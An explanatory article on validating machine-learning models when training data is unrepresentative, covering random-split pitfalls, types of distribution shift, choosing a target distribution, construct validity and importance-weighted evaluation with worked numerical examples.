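# Validating models on out-of-distribution data when the training data is known to be unrepresentative

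## Why a random held-out sample can mislead

Out-of-distribution validation means testing a machine-learning model on data that deliberately differs from its training data. Developers usually set aside a random part of their data, train the model on the rest, and use its score on the reserved part to predict how it will perform in use. This works when the collected data resembles the data the model will be used on. But if the collected data has a fault, such as a missing kind of patient or labels from careless annotators, the reserved part has the same fault, so a model that has learned the fault still scores well.

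### Training, validation and test sets

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that pair an input with its correct output, called the label. Developers usually divide these examples into three sets. They fit the model's parameters on the training set and use the validation set to choose between models or settings. *How (and why) to create a good validation set* (Thomas, 2017) gives the example of choosing whether a random forest should have 40 trees or 50. Developers then use the test set to estimate the performance of the model they finally chose. The test set has to be separate because anyone who tries enough models will find one that does well on the validation set by luck. When data is scarce, developers can use cross-validation, in which they cut the data into several parts, train on all but one, score the model on the part left out, repeat this for each part and average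 the scores. Some authors swap the words "validation" and "test", so it is worth checking how a given set was used.

Common software splits data at random, which Thomas considers a poor choice for many real problems. For example, a grocery chain in Ecuador wants to forecast the second half of August from everything before it. A random split would let the model train on the days on either side of each day it has to predict. In another example, an insurer wants to recognise distracted drivers from photographs, and will apply the model to drivers who don't appear in its data. A random split puts one photo of a man drinking a soda in the training set and a nearly identical one in the validation set. Thomas recommends holding out the latest dates in the first case and whole drivers in the second.

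Textbooks require the test set to follow the same distribution as the training set, whereas Thomas requires it to represent the data the model will see in future. These rules are easy to confuse, but they agree only if the training data already represents that future data. *The true test dataset for a generalised task*, a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the three-way split works as long as the task is to process similar data in a similar way.

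### What a random split estimates

Training data comes from a process that produces pairs of an input x and a label y, each pair with some probability. This process is called the training distribution, P. Examples are independent and identically distributed if they all come from P and none depends on the others. A random split of such examples guarantees only that both parts are drawn from the same distribution, P.

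Now let h be a trained model and ℓ a loss function, which puts a number on each mistake; the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The risk of h is its expected loss. There are two risks to consider, one under P and one under Q, the target distribution on which the model is meant to do well:

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(x),y)] \qquad R_Q(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\ell(h(x),y)]$$

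Nobody can compute either exactly. With n held-out examples from P, the developer computes the average loss instead:

$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i)$$

As n grows, this average converges to R_P(h). Hoeffding's inequality gives the speed. In the form that appears in *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026), for a fixed model and independent test items, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

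$$|\hat{R}(h) - R_P(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

At 95% confidence, 1,000 held-out examples pin the error rate down to within 4.3 percentage points and 10,000 to within 1.4. These are good guarantees, and they need no assumption about how the model works inside. But they concern P. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, make the point that Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between an estimate and its own true risk, and not the distance to any other risk. Writing the error of the forecast as a sum makes this plain:

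$$R_Q(h) - \hat{R}(h) = [R_P(h) - \hat{R}(h)] + [R_Q(h) - R_P(h)]$$

A larger random held-out sample reduces sampling error, but it does not reduce the error that comes from the difference between the training and target distributions. It only makes the estimate of performance on the training distribution more precise.

There is no general limit to how far a random-split score can be from a model's accuracy on the target distribution. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a case in which the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped while the pictures stay the same. A classifier with 98% accuracy on held-out data would have 2% on the target, and no one could detect the change from the inputs alone. Estimating accuracy on the target therefore requires some assumption about how the training distribution P relates to the target distribution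 Q. A developer who reads a random-split score as a forecast assumes that P and Q are equal.

### Two models and two groups

A wrong forecast may be tolerable if it still leads to the right choice of model. Often it does not, and a small invented example is enough to show why. Suppose the inputs fall into two groups. Group 1 makes up 90% of the training data but only half of the target. Two candidate models have these accuracies, in per cent:

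| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Held-out data (90% group 1) | Target (50% group 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 77.5 |
| Model B | 90 | 85 | 89.5 | 87.5 |

Suppose one group makes up 90% of the held-out data and another makes up 10%. Model A scores 95 on the first group and 60 on the second, so its held-out score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5. Model B scores 90 and 85, so its held-out score is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 85 = 89.5. On the target both groups count equally, so A scores 77.5 and B scores 87.5. A developer who trusts the held-out data picks A for its two-point lead, even though A is ten points worse on the target. Collecting more data of the same kind can make the developer more confident in this mistake, because with 100,000 held-out examples each held-out score is precise to within half a point and A's lead is very unlikely to be due to chance.

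Which model scores higher overall depends on group 1's share of the data. A scores 5 points higher than B on group 1 and 25 points lower on group 2, so A wins only when group 1 makes up more than five-sixths of the data, about 83%. A developer who knows only that group 2 will make up at least a fifth of the target data can therefore prefer B. The ranking can reverse only because each model is better on one group. If one model were better on both, it would win under any mix, and the held-out data would rank the two correctly even though both scores would be wrong.

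Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, trained networks to recognise places in an old German silver mine from faint magnetic distortions measured by a smartphone. They trained 112 matched configurations on each of three data splits. Median precision, averaged over the places, was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone absent from training, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person carrying it were new. Once the researchers left out 16 configurations with a deliberately poor input, the random split was almost no help in choosing a configuration for new phones. Its rank correlation was −0.05 with the new-phone test and −0.11 with the new-person test (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The rank correlation between the two harder tests was 0.82.

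Part of that gap comes from overlap between the training and test data rather than from a difference between P and Q. The networks took overlapping windows of the signal as input, and at the main setting neighbouring windows shared 99.86% of their samples, so a random split put near-copies of most test windows into the training set. Spacing the windows 100 samples apart instead of 2 cut the random-split precision by a median of 0.256. Wider spacing also leaves less training data, so Platte and colleagues cannot attribute the whole drop to the near-copies. Still, the examples were not independent, and 0.992 was probably too high even as an estimate for new recordings by the same people with the same phones. Thomas's two photos of one driver create the same problem on a smaller scale.

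Classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models have a similar weakness. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and benign prompts and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations. Cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, where AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt above a random benign one. When Fomin instead held out one whole dataset at a time, AUROC fell to 0.912. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five entirely benign, so recognising a prompt's source was often enough to label it, and a separate classifier could identify the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Classifiers that use this shortcut can score well on a random split because every source appears in both the training and test data. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, lists optimistic estimates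 and poor resemblance to deployment among the known drawbacks of random splits.

However, Hardt reports in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* that model rankings on ImageNet, the dominant image classification benchmark of the 2010s, carry over well to many other datasets, although the scores do not. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset full of noisy web data and meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the leading model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same. A shift between P and Q is therefore a reason to doubt the ranking on held-out data, but it does not prove that the ranking is wrong.

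### How the training and target distributions come apart

The probability of a pair (x, y) factors as P(x)P(y|x) or as P(y)P(x|y), and the standard kinds of shift correspond to a change in one factor while the other stays the same. The names for these shifts vary between authors, so the definitions below follow *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012), which was written largely to sort them out.

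In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs differs between training (P) and deployment (Q), so P(x) ≠ Q(x), but the correct label for any given input stays the same, so P(y|x) = Q(y|x). A textbook example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then used on cartoons. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the model may have relied on fur texture, which cartoons lack.

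In label shift, the converse case, the proportions of the labels change but the distribution of inputs within each label does not: P(y) ≠ Q(y), while P(x|y) = Q(x|y). *Machine Learning Q and AI* gives the example of a spam filter trained on mail that is half spam and used on mail that is one-tenth spam. Suppose the filter catches 95% of spam and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate mail. On the held-out sample, which is also half spam, 95% of what it flags is spam. In the real inbox that falls to 68%, so nearly a third of the flagged mail is legitimate. Overall accuracy is 95% in both places, so a developer who watched only accuracy would not notice the problem.

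Sometimes the relation between input and label changes (P(y|x) ≠ Q(y|x)) while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this concept shift. For example, the everyday word for the same can of soft drink depends on where in the United States the speaker lives. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) describes a pattern of patchy opacity in chest X-rays that might have counted as bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and as COVID-19 afterwards. On held-out X-rays from 2019, the outdated diagnosis would be scored as correct.

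Selection bias is better understood as a cause of shift than as a kind of shift. The data comes from the right population, but some members were more likely to be included. Kouw and Loog give the example of a survey on whether a city is overcrowded, taken on the main square, where people who live in the crowded centre are easiest to find. If s = 1 marks the cases that enter the data, then P(x, y) = Q(x, y | s = 1). Selection that depends only on the inputs can produce covariate shift, and selection that depends only on the label can produce label shift. Selection that depends on both can produce any kind of shift, while purely random selection produces none. Sometimes past decisions determine which outcomes are recorded. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it granted the loan, so no random split of its records contains a rejected applicant's outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution*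 (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) treats the case where outcomes are recorded selectively in this way and covariate shift is also present. Reweighting the recorded cases can sometimes correct the estimate, but not for a type of applicant the bank always rejected.

Labels can be biased, meaning wrong in a consistent direction, even when the inputs are representative. For example, a model might be trained to grade essays for content using marks from a teacher who deducts for untidy handwriting. Formally, this looks like a change in the relation between input and label, since P(y|x) includes her handwriting deductions and Q(y|x) does not. But the true relation has not changed, and the recorded labels were wrong from the start. The held-out essays carry her marks too, so a model that copies her deductions scores higher on them than one that grades fairly.

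### Known faults and suspected ones

In *Extensions of the External Validation for Checking Learned Model Interpretability and Generalizability*, Ho, Phua and colleagues (2020) observe that collected data is always a sample and that nobody can rule out error or bias in it. They note that cross-validation on a biased sample uses a test set "biased in the same way". They recommend external validation, which means testing on data from an independent source, or from several if possible. Among 40 recent papers on classifiers from the Nature group's journals, they found 20 with no evaluation on a clearly independent dataset.

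External validation is the best plan when people only suspect that the training data is unrepresentative and don't know which difference matters. They test the model on data from elsewhere to see whether it fails. But that data may be unrepresentative in the same way. For example, testing at a second hospital with the same brand of scanner would not show whether the model depends on that brand.

When data is known to be unrepresentative, the developer can identify the problem before looking at any score. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a startup that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company used students from a university campus as its healthy controls. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels, diet or alcohol consumption without detecting the disease, and it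 would still have scored well on any random held-out sample. Because the flaw in the controls was identifiable, so was the missing evaluation data, which was blood from healthy men of the patients' age. A small sample can be enough. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100 such samples estimate the false-alarm rate only to within 14 percentage points, which is too imprecise to compare two good tests but would easily expose one that flags nearly every older man.

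A suspected fault can become a known one partway through a project. Ho and colleagues cite a medical-imaging team who noticed only after training that their network relied heavily on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, which describes the equipment rather than the patient. Before then, the team could only have tested on outside images and hoped to expose any fault. Once they knew about this one, the right test was clearly to use X-rays from different equipment.

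To choose a validation set, developers need to know what the model is for as well as what its training data lacks. The LessWrong post gives the example of a model that describes how a program would run and was trained only on Python code. Its developers know exactly what their data lacks. If the model is meant to describe programs in general, Java code is the right test. If it is meant to describe Python programs, Java is irrelevant, and Python written in a very different style would be a better test.

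## Deciding what the evaluation data should represent

A developer has to choose the target distribution Q before building an evaluation set, and for most models, more than one choice is reasonable. Q can represent the data the model will receive in use, the task in general, or an idealised version of the world without some known fault.

### Three possible targets

The essay-grading model learned from a teacher who deducts marks for untidy handwriting. Its evaluation data could represent the data expected in use, which might be next year's essays from the same school with the marks she would give them. It could also represent the general task of grading any essay for content, including essays from ages and subjects she has never taught. Or it could represent an idealised target, such as next year's essays with marks from someone who ignores handwriting.

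The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose a fifth of the essays are untidy, and both models judge content correctly on 90% of both tidy and untidy essays. Model C copies the teacher's deductions for untidiness, while Model D ignores handwriting. C then agrees with the teacher on 90% of essays, but D agrees with her on only 72% because it never lowers the mark of an untidy essay. If the same essays are marked for content alone, D scores 90% and C scores 72%.

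When a known group of people will use the model for a known job, the natural choice is evaluation data that matches the data expected in use. The score is then a forecast that people can check later, for example against the number of patients the model misdiagnoses next month. Common cases count for more than rare ones, as they will in practice. But the developer has to predict how the model will be used, and records of past use can mislead. A bank's records, for example, don't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid their loans.

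The task in general is a better target when developers can't list the uses in advance, as with a language model that will serve millions of people. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, rather than how it does on any particular benchmark, because that ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children. But nobody can draw a random sample from all possible mathematics, so the developer has to choose the questions, and that choice affects the score.

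An idealised target suits cases where even the deployment data has a fault that the model should not reproduce. If the model is to replace the teacher, testing it on more of her marks would only measure how well it copies her. Someone has to decide what the correct marks would have been and defend that standard. The resulting score also does not predict how often the teacher will agree with the model.

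A project can use several targets as long as it keeps a separate score for each. Averaging the two scores above gives 81% for both C and D, which hides the only difference between them.

### Writing the target down

In *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, Gal (2024) says that when he advises startups, he starts "from the end" by defining the evaluation and its measure of success. He illustrates the difficulty with a competition he helped to run for software that finds brain tumours on MRI scans. A naive first rule was that the software should not mark normal tissue as tumour, but a program that always answered "no tumour" would pass. Requiring the software to find the tumours as well would fail that program, but the combined rule would still penalise software for one false speck on the far side of the brain that would not affect the surgery. The organisers needed many meetings to arrive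 at a usable measure.

It is best to have these arguments before gathering any data, because otherwise the data that is easiest to get tends to become the target. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. In 12.3% of them the designers took all their test items from readily accessible datasets, and in another 27.0% they took some of them that way. A written target should cover the following:

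1. Name the decision that the score will inform, such as which of two models to release.
2. Say who or what supplies the inputs, including the people, equipment, places and dates, and how to draw items from them.
3. Say what counts as a correct label, who decides it, what information they see, and what happens when competent judges disagree.
4. List every known difference between the training data and the target, and say which ones the evaluation has to cover.
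5. Decide how much each group of cases counts, because the weights can change which model comes out ahead.
6. List anything a test item requires that the evaluation is not meant to measure, such as background knowledge or a strict answer format.
7. Write down which results would change the decision.

Bean and colleagues particularly recommend naming the aspects of a skill that a benchmark leaves out, and scoring the components of a skill separately.

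For steps 2 to 4 it helps to describe the training data and the target under the same headings. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, uses five: object, population, conditions, outcome and period. He designed them for checking whether the result of one study can support the next step in an argument, but they work here too. For the startup whose blood test used students as healthy controls, an invented record might look like this:

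| | Training data | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Object | The classifier's raw score | A positive or negative result at the clinic's threshold |
| Population | Patients and healthy students | Older men who come for screening, most of them healthy |
| Conditions | Patients' blood from a clinic, students' blood from a campus | All blood from a clinic |
| Outcome | "Ill" for every patient, "healthy" for every student | Disease confirmed or ruled out by further tests |
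| Period | One past year | The next two years |

The population row records the known fault, the age of the healthy controls. The conditions row shows another possible shortcut. The campus may have stored its samples differently, and a classifier could separate the groups by storage alone. Collecting blood from older men on the campus would remove the age difference but not any storage difference, so the startup needs blood collected at the clinic from healthy older men.

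### The case for testing as far away as possible

For a general task, the LessWrong post about Python and Java recommends a test set that is as far as possible from the training and validation data but still belongs to the task. It argues that an ordinary test set catches a model that has overfitted its training sample, but not one that has fitted the distribution behind the sample instead of the task. A developer might train on Python and C++, add Lisp for validation, and keep Java for the test. If the model describes Java programs correctly, it has probably learned to describe programs in general, not just a certain kind of Python. The post cites SCAN, a 2018 study in which models that did well on random splits of an artificial command language failed on new combinations of its commands.

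For an imaginary cooking assistant, Gal recommends the milder step of putting different cuisines in the training and test sets, so that the model can't rely on very similar questions it has already seen.

Bayes's rule shows how much a distant test can establish. Suppose a developer has trained a model only on Python and thinks the model is equally likely to have learned the general skill or only patterns specific to Python. The table uses invented chances of passing three tests. The last test is in Prolog, a language in which programmers write facts and rules instead of a sequence of steps.

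| Test | Chance of passing with the general skill | Chance of passing with Python patterns only | Probability of the general skill after a pass | Probability of the general skill after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Python programs | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |
| Java programs | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |
| Prolog programs | 30% | 1% | 97% | 41% |

New Python programs are little help with this question, because the model will probably pass whether or not it has the general skill. A pass on Java raises the probability that it has the skill from 50% to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.10), or 89%, and a pass on Prolog raises it to 97%. So success far from the training data is strong evidence, as the post claims.

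But the model would pass the Prolog test only about one time in six, and a failure would lower the probability that it has the general skill only from 50% to 41%, because even a model with the skill would usually fail. With these numbers, Java is the more informative test on average, although it is closer to Python. The most distant test is a good choice for a developer who expects the model to pass. A developer who plans to use failures to guide further work should choose a test that a model with the skill would usually pass.

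### Why failure is ambiguous

A model can fail on Java because its training data lacked something Java requires. In current versions of Python, 7 / 2 equals 3.5, but in Java it equals 3 because Java drops the fraction when it divides whole numbers. A model trained only on Python can't learn this rule from its data, however well it follows the steps of a program.

Bean and colleagues recommend testing such background knowledge directly and adjusting the score, so that a lack of knowledge does not look like a lack of skill. They give the same advice about answer formats, since 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require a specific format that can itself be difficult for a model. For the Java test, the developer could ask for the value of 7 / 2 on its own, or supply the relevant rules with each program. If the model can explain every line of a loop but still gets the result wrong, the error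 is unlikely to come from missing facts about Java.

Success can be ambiguous too, if the developer doesn't know everything that went into the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that one family of language models may seem better than another only because its developers made more use of knowledge about the test tasks during training. They don't consider this malpractice, but it confounds the comparison. Similarly, if a language model read millions of lines of Java before its developers fine-tuned it on Python, the Java test is close to its training data. Developers can make comparisons between models fairer by fine-tuning every model on the same task material before the test, but this brings the test closer to the training data, so a pass is weaker evidence of a general skill.

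### Distance and the shifts that use will bring

Data can be far from the training distribution and still be unlike the data the model will be used on. For example, a company might want a model to describe its own Python programs, which are longer and use newer libraries than the training programs. A good score on short Java programs would not show that the model can handle longer programs or newer libraries.

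Distance is also hard to define. Java's syntax differs from Python's, but both languages have loops and functions. A multithreaded Python program uses ordinary Python syntax, but the order of its steps can vary between runs. Which of the two is further from ordinary Python depends on what the model has learned to rely on, and the developer usually doesn't know that.

Even a seemingly small difference can matter. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so the score would not predict performance on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers, where language models struggle. A developer with users in mind would do better to change the numbers than to test a more obscure branch of mathematics.

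Testing on one distribution shift can sometimes substitute for testing on another. In the silver-mine study, the networks ranked similarly on the new-phone test and the new-person test. But both tests included a new phone, so this is weak evidence that models rank similarly under unrelated shifts.

### Deciding what belongs to the task

The LessWrong post lets the programmer decide what the task includes, so Java is part of it if the programmer wants it to be. That is hard to avoid, but it means two developers can run the same test and make different claims about it. Psychologists have long called this the problem of construct validity. A test has construct validity if it measures what its users claim it measures, such as intelligence or mathematical reasoning.

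*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for construct validity into types, and the type that matters most depends on the target chosen for the evaluation data. If the target is the task in general, the main concern is content validity, meaning whether the evaluation covers the full skill or only the part that is easy to measure. If the target is the data expected in use, the main concern is predictive validity, meaning whether the score predicts performance in deployment. If the target is idealised, the developer has to show that the corrected labels are a sound standard, since the goal is no longer to match the recorded labels.

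Reynolds uses a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to explain why a high score alone can't settle what a model has learned. Every emerald examined so far is green, which fits the hypothesis that all emeralds are green. It fits equally well the hypothesis that all emeralds are "grue", a made-up word for green things examined before some future date and blue things examined after it. The two hypotheses differ only in what they predict for emeralds examined after that date. Similarly, a high score on a legal benchmark fits "general legal reasoning", "answering legal questions about a supplied text" and "recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". More questions of the same kind may not separate these descriptions, but a request for a memo that requires the model to find and compare current sources could.

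This is also a reason to doubt that Java is a sufficient test. A good score could mean that the model describes programs in general, or only programs made of loops and assignments, or only short textbook programs. A developer can list the narrower explanations for a good score and look for test items on which they predict different results. Long programs from real companies would test the textbook explanation, and Prolog would test the one about loops. This also gives the developer a specific reason to include each item, beyond its distance from the training data.

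Benchmark designers often skip this work. Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed defined what they measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports the criticism that nobody can tell whether a benchmark succeeds without a clear definition, and that this is especially serious for benchmarks of general capability. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls on evaluators to publish results for each question, since totals alone make it hard to work out what drives a score.

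*Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, argues that assumptions carried over from tests for people make it harder to decide what evaluation data should represent. For instance, an exam for people rarely repeats a question in different words. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, so a developer who claims that a model has a general skill should include rephrased questions in the evaluation.

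Evaluators who combine many benchmarks still need to define what the data should represent. Kearns examined statistical models that extract a few underlying capabilities from a large table of benchmark scores. In the standard version used by social scientists, the dominant "capability" appeared to mostly reflect the size of the language model. His own version, which accounts for size separately, predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method based on trends in model scale.

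Commercial claims can go beyond the evidence in the same way. Reynolds cites vendors who advertised their legal research software as free of hallucinations (invented facts or sources) because it retrieved real documents. Researchers who tested such tools found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The vendors had based their claim on the software's design, when they needed to test it on a sample of lawyers' actual questions.

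### When to use other methods

Ordinary validation is enough when the training data comes from the target distribution and the train-test split keeps related examples on the same side. A company that runs a model can keep its data representative by adding recent cases to the test set and moving older ones into the training data. This works well while the shifts are modest.

It can also be enough when the known fault is small. Suppose that a share ε of the target cases is missing from the training data, which otherwise matches the target. If F is the distribution of the missing cases, then Q = (1 − ε)P + εF, and

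$$R_Q(h) - R_P(h) = \varepsilon\,[R_F(h) - R_P(h)]$$

When the loss lies between 0 and 1, this difference can't exceed ε in either direction. If the missing cases make up 2% of the target, the error rates on the target and training distributions differ by at most two percentage points. A model that leads by more than ε/(1 − ε) on the training distribution, here about 2.04 points, also leads on the target, even if it gets every missing case wrong and its rival gets them all right.

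Comparing two models requires a wider margin when some labels are wrong. If a share ε of the recorded labels is wrong, only a lead of more than 2ε is sure to survive correcting them, because each correction can take a right answer from one model and give one to the other. In the essay example a fifth of the marks were wrong, so a safe lead would have been more than 40 points. Model C led by only 18, and the ranking reversed. Both rules concern averages, so a hospital that treats few children still needs to test on children if errors on them would be unacceptable.

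When the fault is too large to ignore, it is often better to collect target data and train on it. Validation only helps a developer choose among the models they already have. If every version of the blood test separates students from older men, the version that scores best on healthy older men may still be useless. If the startup had blood from a few thousand healthy older men, it should add patients' samples from the same clinics, train on most of the data, and hold out the rest at random. Ordinary validation would then work again. If it had samples from only 100 such men, it should usually keep most of them for evaluation.

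Out-of-distribution validation is most useful when target data is too scarce or expensive to train on, or does not exist yet. It also requires the developer to decide which distribution to use for choosing between models, a difficulty that the 2020 test suite DomainBed made prominent.

Training on Java will probably make the model better at describing programs, but testing it on Java will then no longer measure how it handles an unfamiliar language. A developer who wants to measure that general skill should set aside another language for the test before adding Java to the training data.

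## Correcting the estimate by reweighting the data you have

Before collecting new evaluation data, a developer can often get a better estimate from the held-out data they already have. If some kinds of cases are rarer in that data than in the target distribution, the developer can give them more weight when averaging the model's errors. This takes very little effort, but it works only if the held-out data contains enough of the rare cases and their labels are correct.

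### Why weighting works

Let p(x) be the probability of an input x in the training distribution and q(x) its probability in the target distribution. Suppose the shift is a covariate shift, so that a given input has the same distribution of correct labels in both. Then the risk on the target is

$$R_Q(h) = \sum_{x,y} q(x)\,P(y|x)\,\ell(h(x),y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x)\,P(y|x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\ell(h(x),y)\right]$$

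The first expression uses P(y|x) in place of Q(y|x), which the assumption allows. The next one multiplies and divides by p(x), so p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. The ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) is called the importance weight, and *Rethinking Importance Weighting for Transfer Learning* (2021) notes that the identity holds for any loss function. With n held-out cases, the developer computes a weighted average:

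$$\hat{R}_w(h) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)\,\ell(h(x_i),y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i)}$$

In the earlier example, model A had accuracies of 95% and 60% on two groups, and model B had 90% and 85%. Suppose there are 1,000 held-out cases, 900 from group 1 and 100 from group 2, while the target is split evenly between the groups. Each group 1 case gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, and each group 2 case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted accuracies are 77.5% for A and 87.5% for B, the same as on the target, so the developer now picks B.

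The weighted estimate is less precise than an ordinary average of 1,000 cases, because half of the total weight falls on 100 of them. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2} = \frac{(900 \times 0.556 + 100 \times 5)^2}{900 \times 0.556^2 + 100 \times 5^2} \approx 360$$

So the 1,000 weighted cases are about as informative as 360 cases drawn at random from the target. The derivation in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) treats the size of the errors as unrelated to the weights. Here, A makes most of its mistakes in the heavily weighted group, so the estimate of its accuracy is only as precise as one from 284 random target cases. The estimate's standard error, the typical amount it is off by chance, is about 2.5 percentage points, which is still small enough to trust B's ten-point lead.

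### Post-stratification

Survey statisticians use the same correction when the people who answer a poll differ from the population. In post-stratification they divide the respondents into cells, such as women under 30, and weight each cell to match its known share of the population. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, which describes a software package for this purpose, give a formula that reduces to

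$$w_h = \frac{P_h}{n_h/n}$$

where P_h is the cell's share of the population and n_h is the number of respondents in it, out of n. The weights of 0.556 and 5 came from this formula, with the two groups as cells. The developer doesn't need to know the probability of every input, only the share of each cell in the target. In return, the developer has to assume that the cases within a cell are alike in the held-out data and the target.

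Finer cells make that assumption safer, but they soon leave too few cases in each cell. Six age bands, two sexes and ten regions make 120 cells, so 1,000 cases would leave an average of about eight in each. Statisticians can fit a regression model that uses data from similar cells, or they can use raking, which adjusts the weights to match one characteristic at a time and repeats until all of them match. Raking needs only the overall shares of each age band, sex and region. But it can match the shares of women and of people over 60 while getting the share of women over 60 wrong, so Sarig and colleagues advise against using it to study subgroups.

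The same method can adapt a language model's benchmark score to a particular use. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) weights benchmark questions by how often their type occurs in deployment. This assumes that a model does equally well on a given type in the benchmark and in deployment. The assumption will probably fail if, for example, "coding" is one type and users' coding questions are much longer than the benchmark's.

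For label shift, the cells are the labels. In the earlier spam example, where spam fell from half of the mail to a tenth, each spam message gets a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each legitimate message gets 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weighted held-out data then gives the correct share of spam among the flagged mail, 68%.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

Images and documents rarely fall into obvious cells. A developer could estimate p(x) and q(x) separately and divide one by the other, but Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection and Its Application to Covariate Shift*, warn against this because it is hard to estimate the probability of an input that has many features. It is usually easier to train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs. This needs a sample of inputs from the target, but no labels for them:

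1. Pool the training inputs with the target inputs and mark where each came from.
2. Train a classifier, such as logistic regression, to estimate the probability π(x) that an input came from the target.
3. Apply it to held-out inputs that it was not trained on.
4. Convert each probability into a weight.

*Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift* (2026) derives the conversion from Bayes's rule, where n_P and n_Q are the numbers of training and target inputs given to the classifier:

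$$w(x) = \frac{n_P}{n_Q} \cdot \frac{\pi(x)}{1-\pi(x)}$$

Suppose the pool has 1,000 training inputs, 100 of them from group 2, and 500 target inputs, 250 of them from group 2. An input from group 2 then has a 250/350 chance of coming from the target, or odds of 250 to 100, so its weight is (1,000/500) × (250/100) = 5, as before.

The weight is very sensitive to small changes in π(x) when π(x) is close to 1. A change from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the weight by about ten, and few classifiers produce probabilities that accurate. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends a maximum weight for this reason.

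The classifier's accuracy can also warn you when reweighting is unlikely to help. *Machine Learning Q and AI* calls the same procedure adversarial validation and uses it to check whether two datasets differ. If the classifier does no better than chance, either the inputs are similar or it failed to detect a difference, and the weights will barely change the estimate. If it separates the two datasets almost perfectly, hardly any held-out cases resemble the target, and reweighting probably won't work.

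Reweighting can work well between these extremes. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tests methods that use held-out errors to put a range around each prediction, meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. On six datasets where the target data was skewed but still overlapped the training data, the unweighted ranges contained the true value 91% of the time, and 83% in the worst subgroup. Weights from a classifier raised these figures to 95% and 92%. However, these higher figures exclude the 26% of cases for which the weighted method gave no usable range.

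### Choosing models with weighted scores

Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, applied the weights to model selection. They ran ordinary cross-validation but multiplied each held-out loss by q(x)/p(x) before averaging. They proved that, for leave-one-out cross-validation, the expected score equals the expected target risk of a model trained on n − 1 cases. The proof holds for any model, loss function or training method, but assumes the weights are finite and known.

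One simulation fitted straight lines to a curve, with training inputs centred on 1 and target inputs centred on 2. A setting controlled how strongly the fit favoured training points that resembled the target data. Over 1,000 repetitions, the average squared error on the target data was 0.356 when ordinary cross-validation chose the setting and 0.077 when weighted cross-validation chose it. The best possible choices gave 0.069.

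The gains on real data were much smaller. Sugiyama and colleagues also tested the method on 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, using a classifier to recognise which of two commands a person intended. Weighted cross-validation led to a better choice than ordinary cross-validation on three sets, by at most 1.3 percentage points, and to an equally good one on the other 11. They caution that an unbiased score can still lead to a bad choice, because it is right only on average and may vary a lot from sample to sample.

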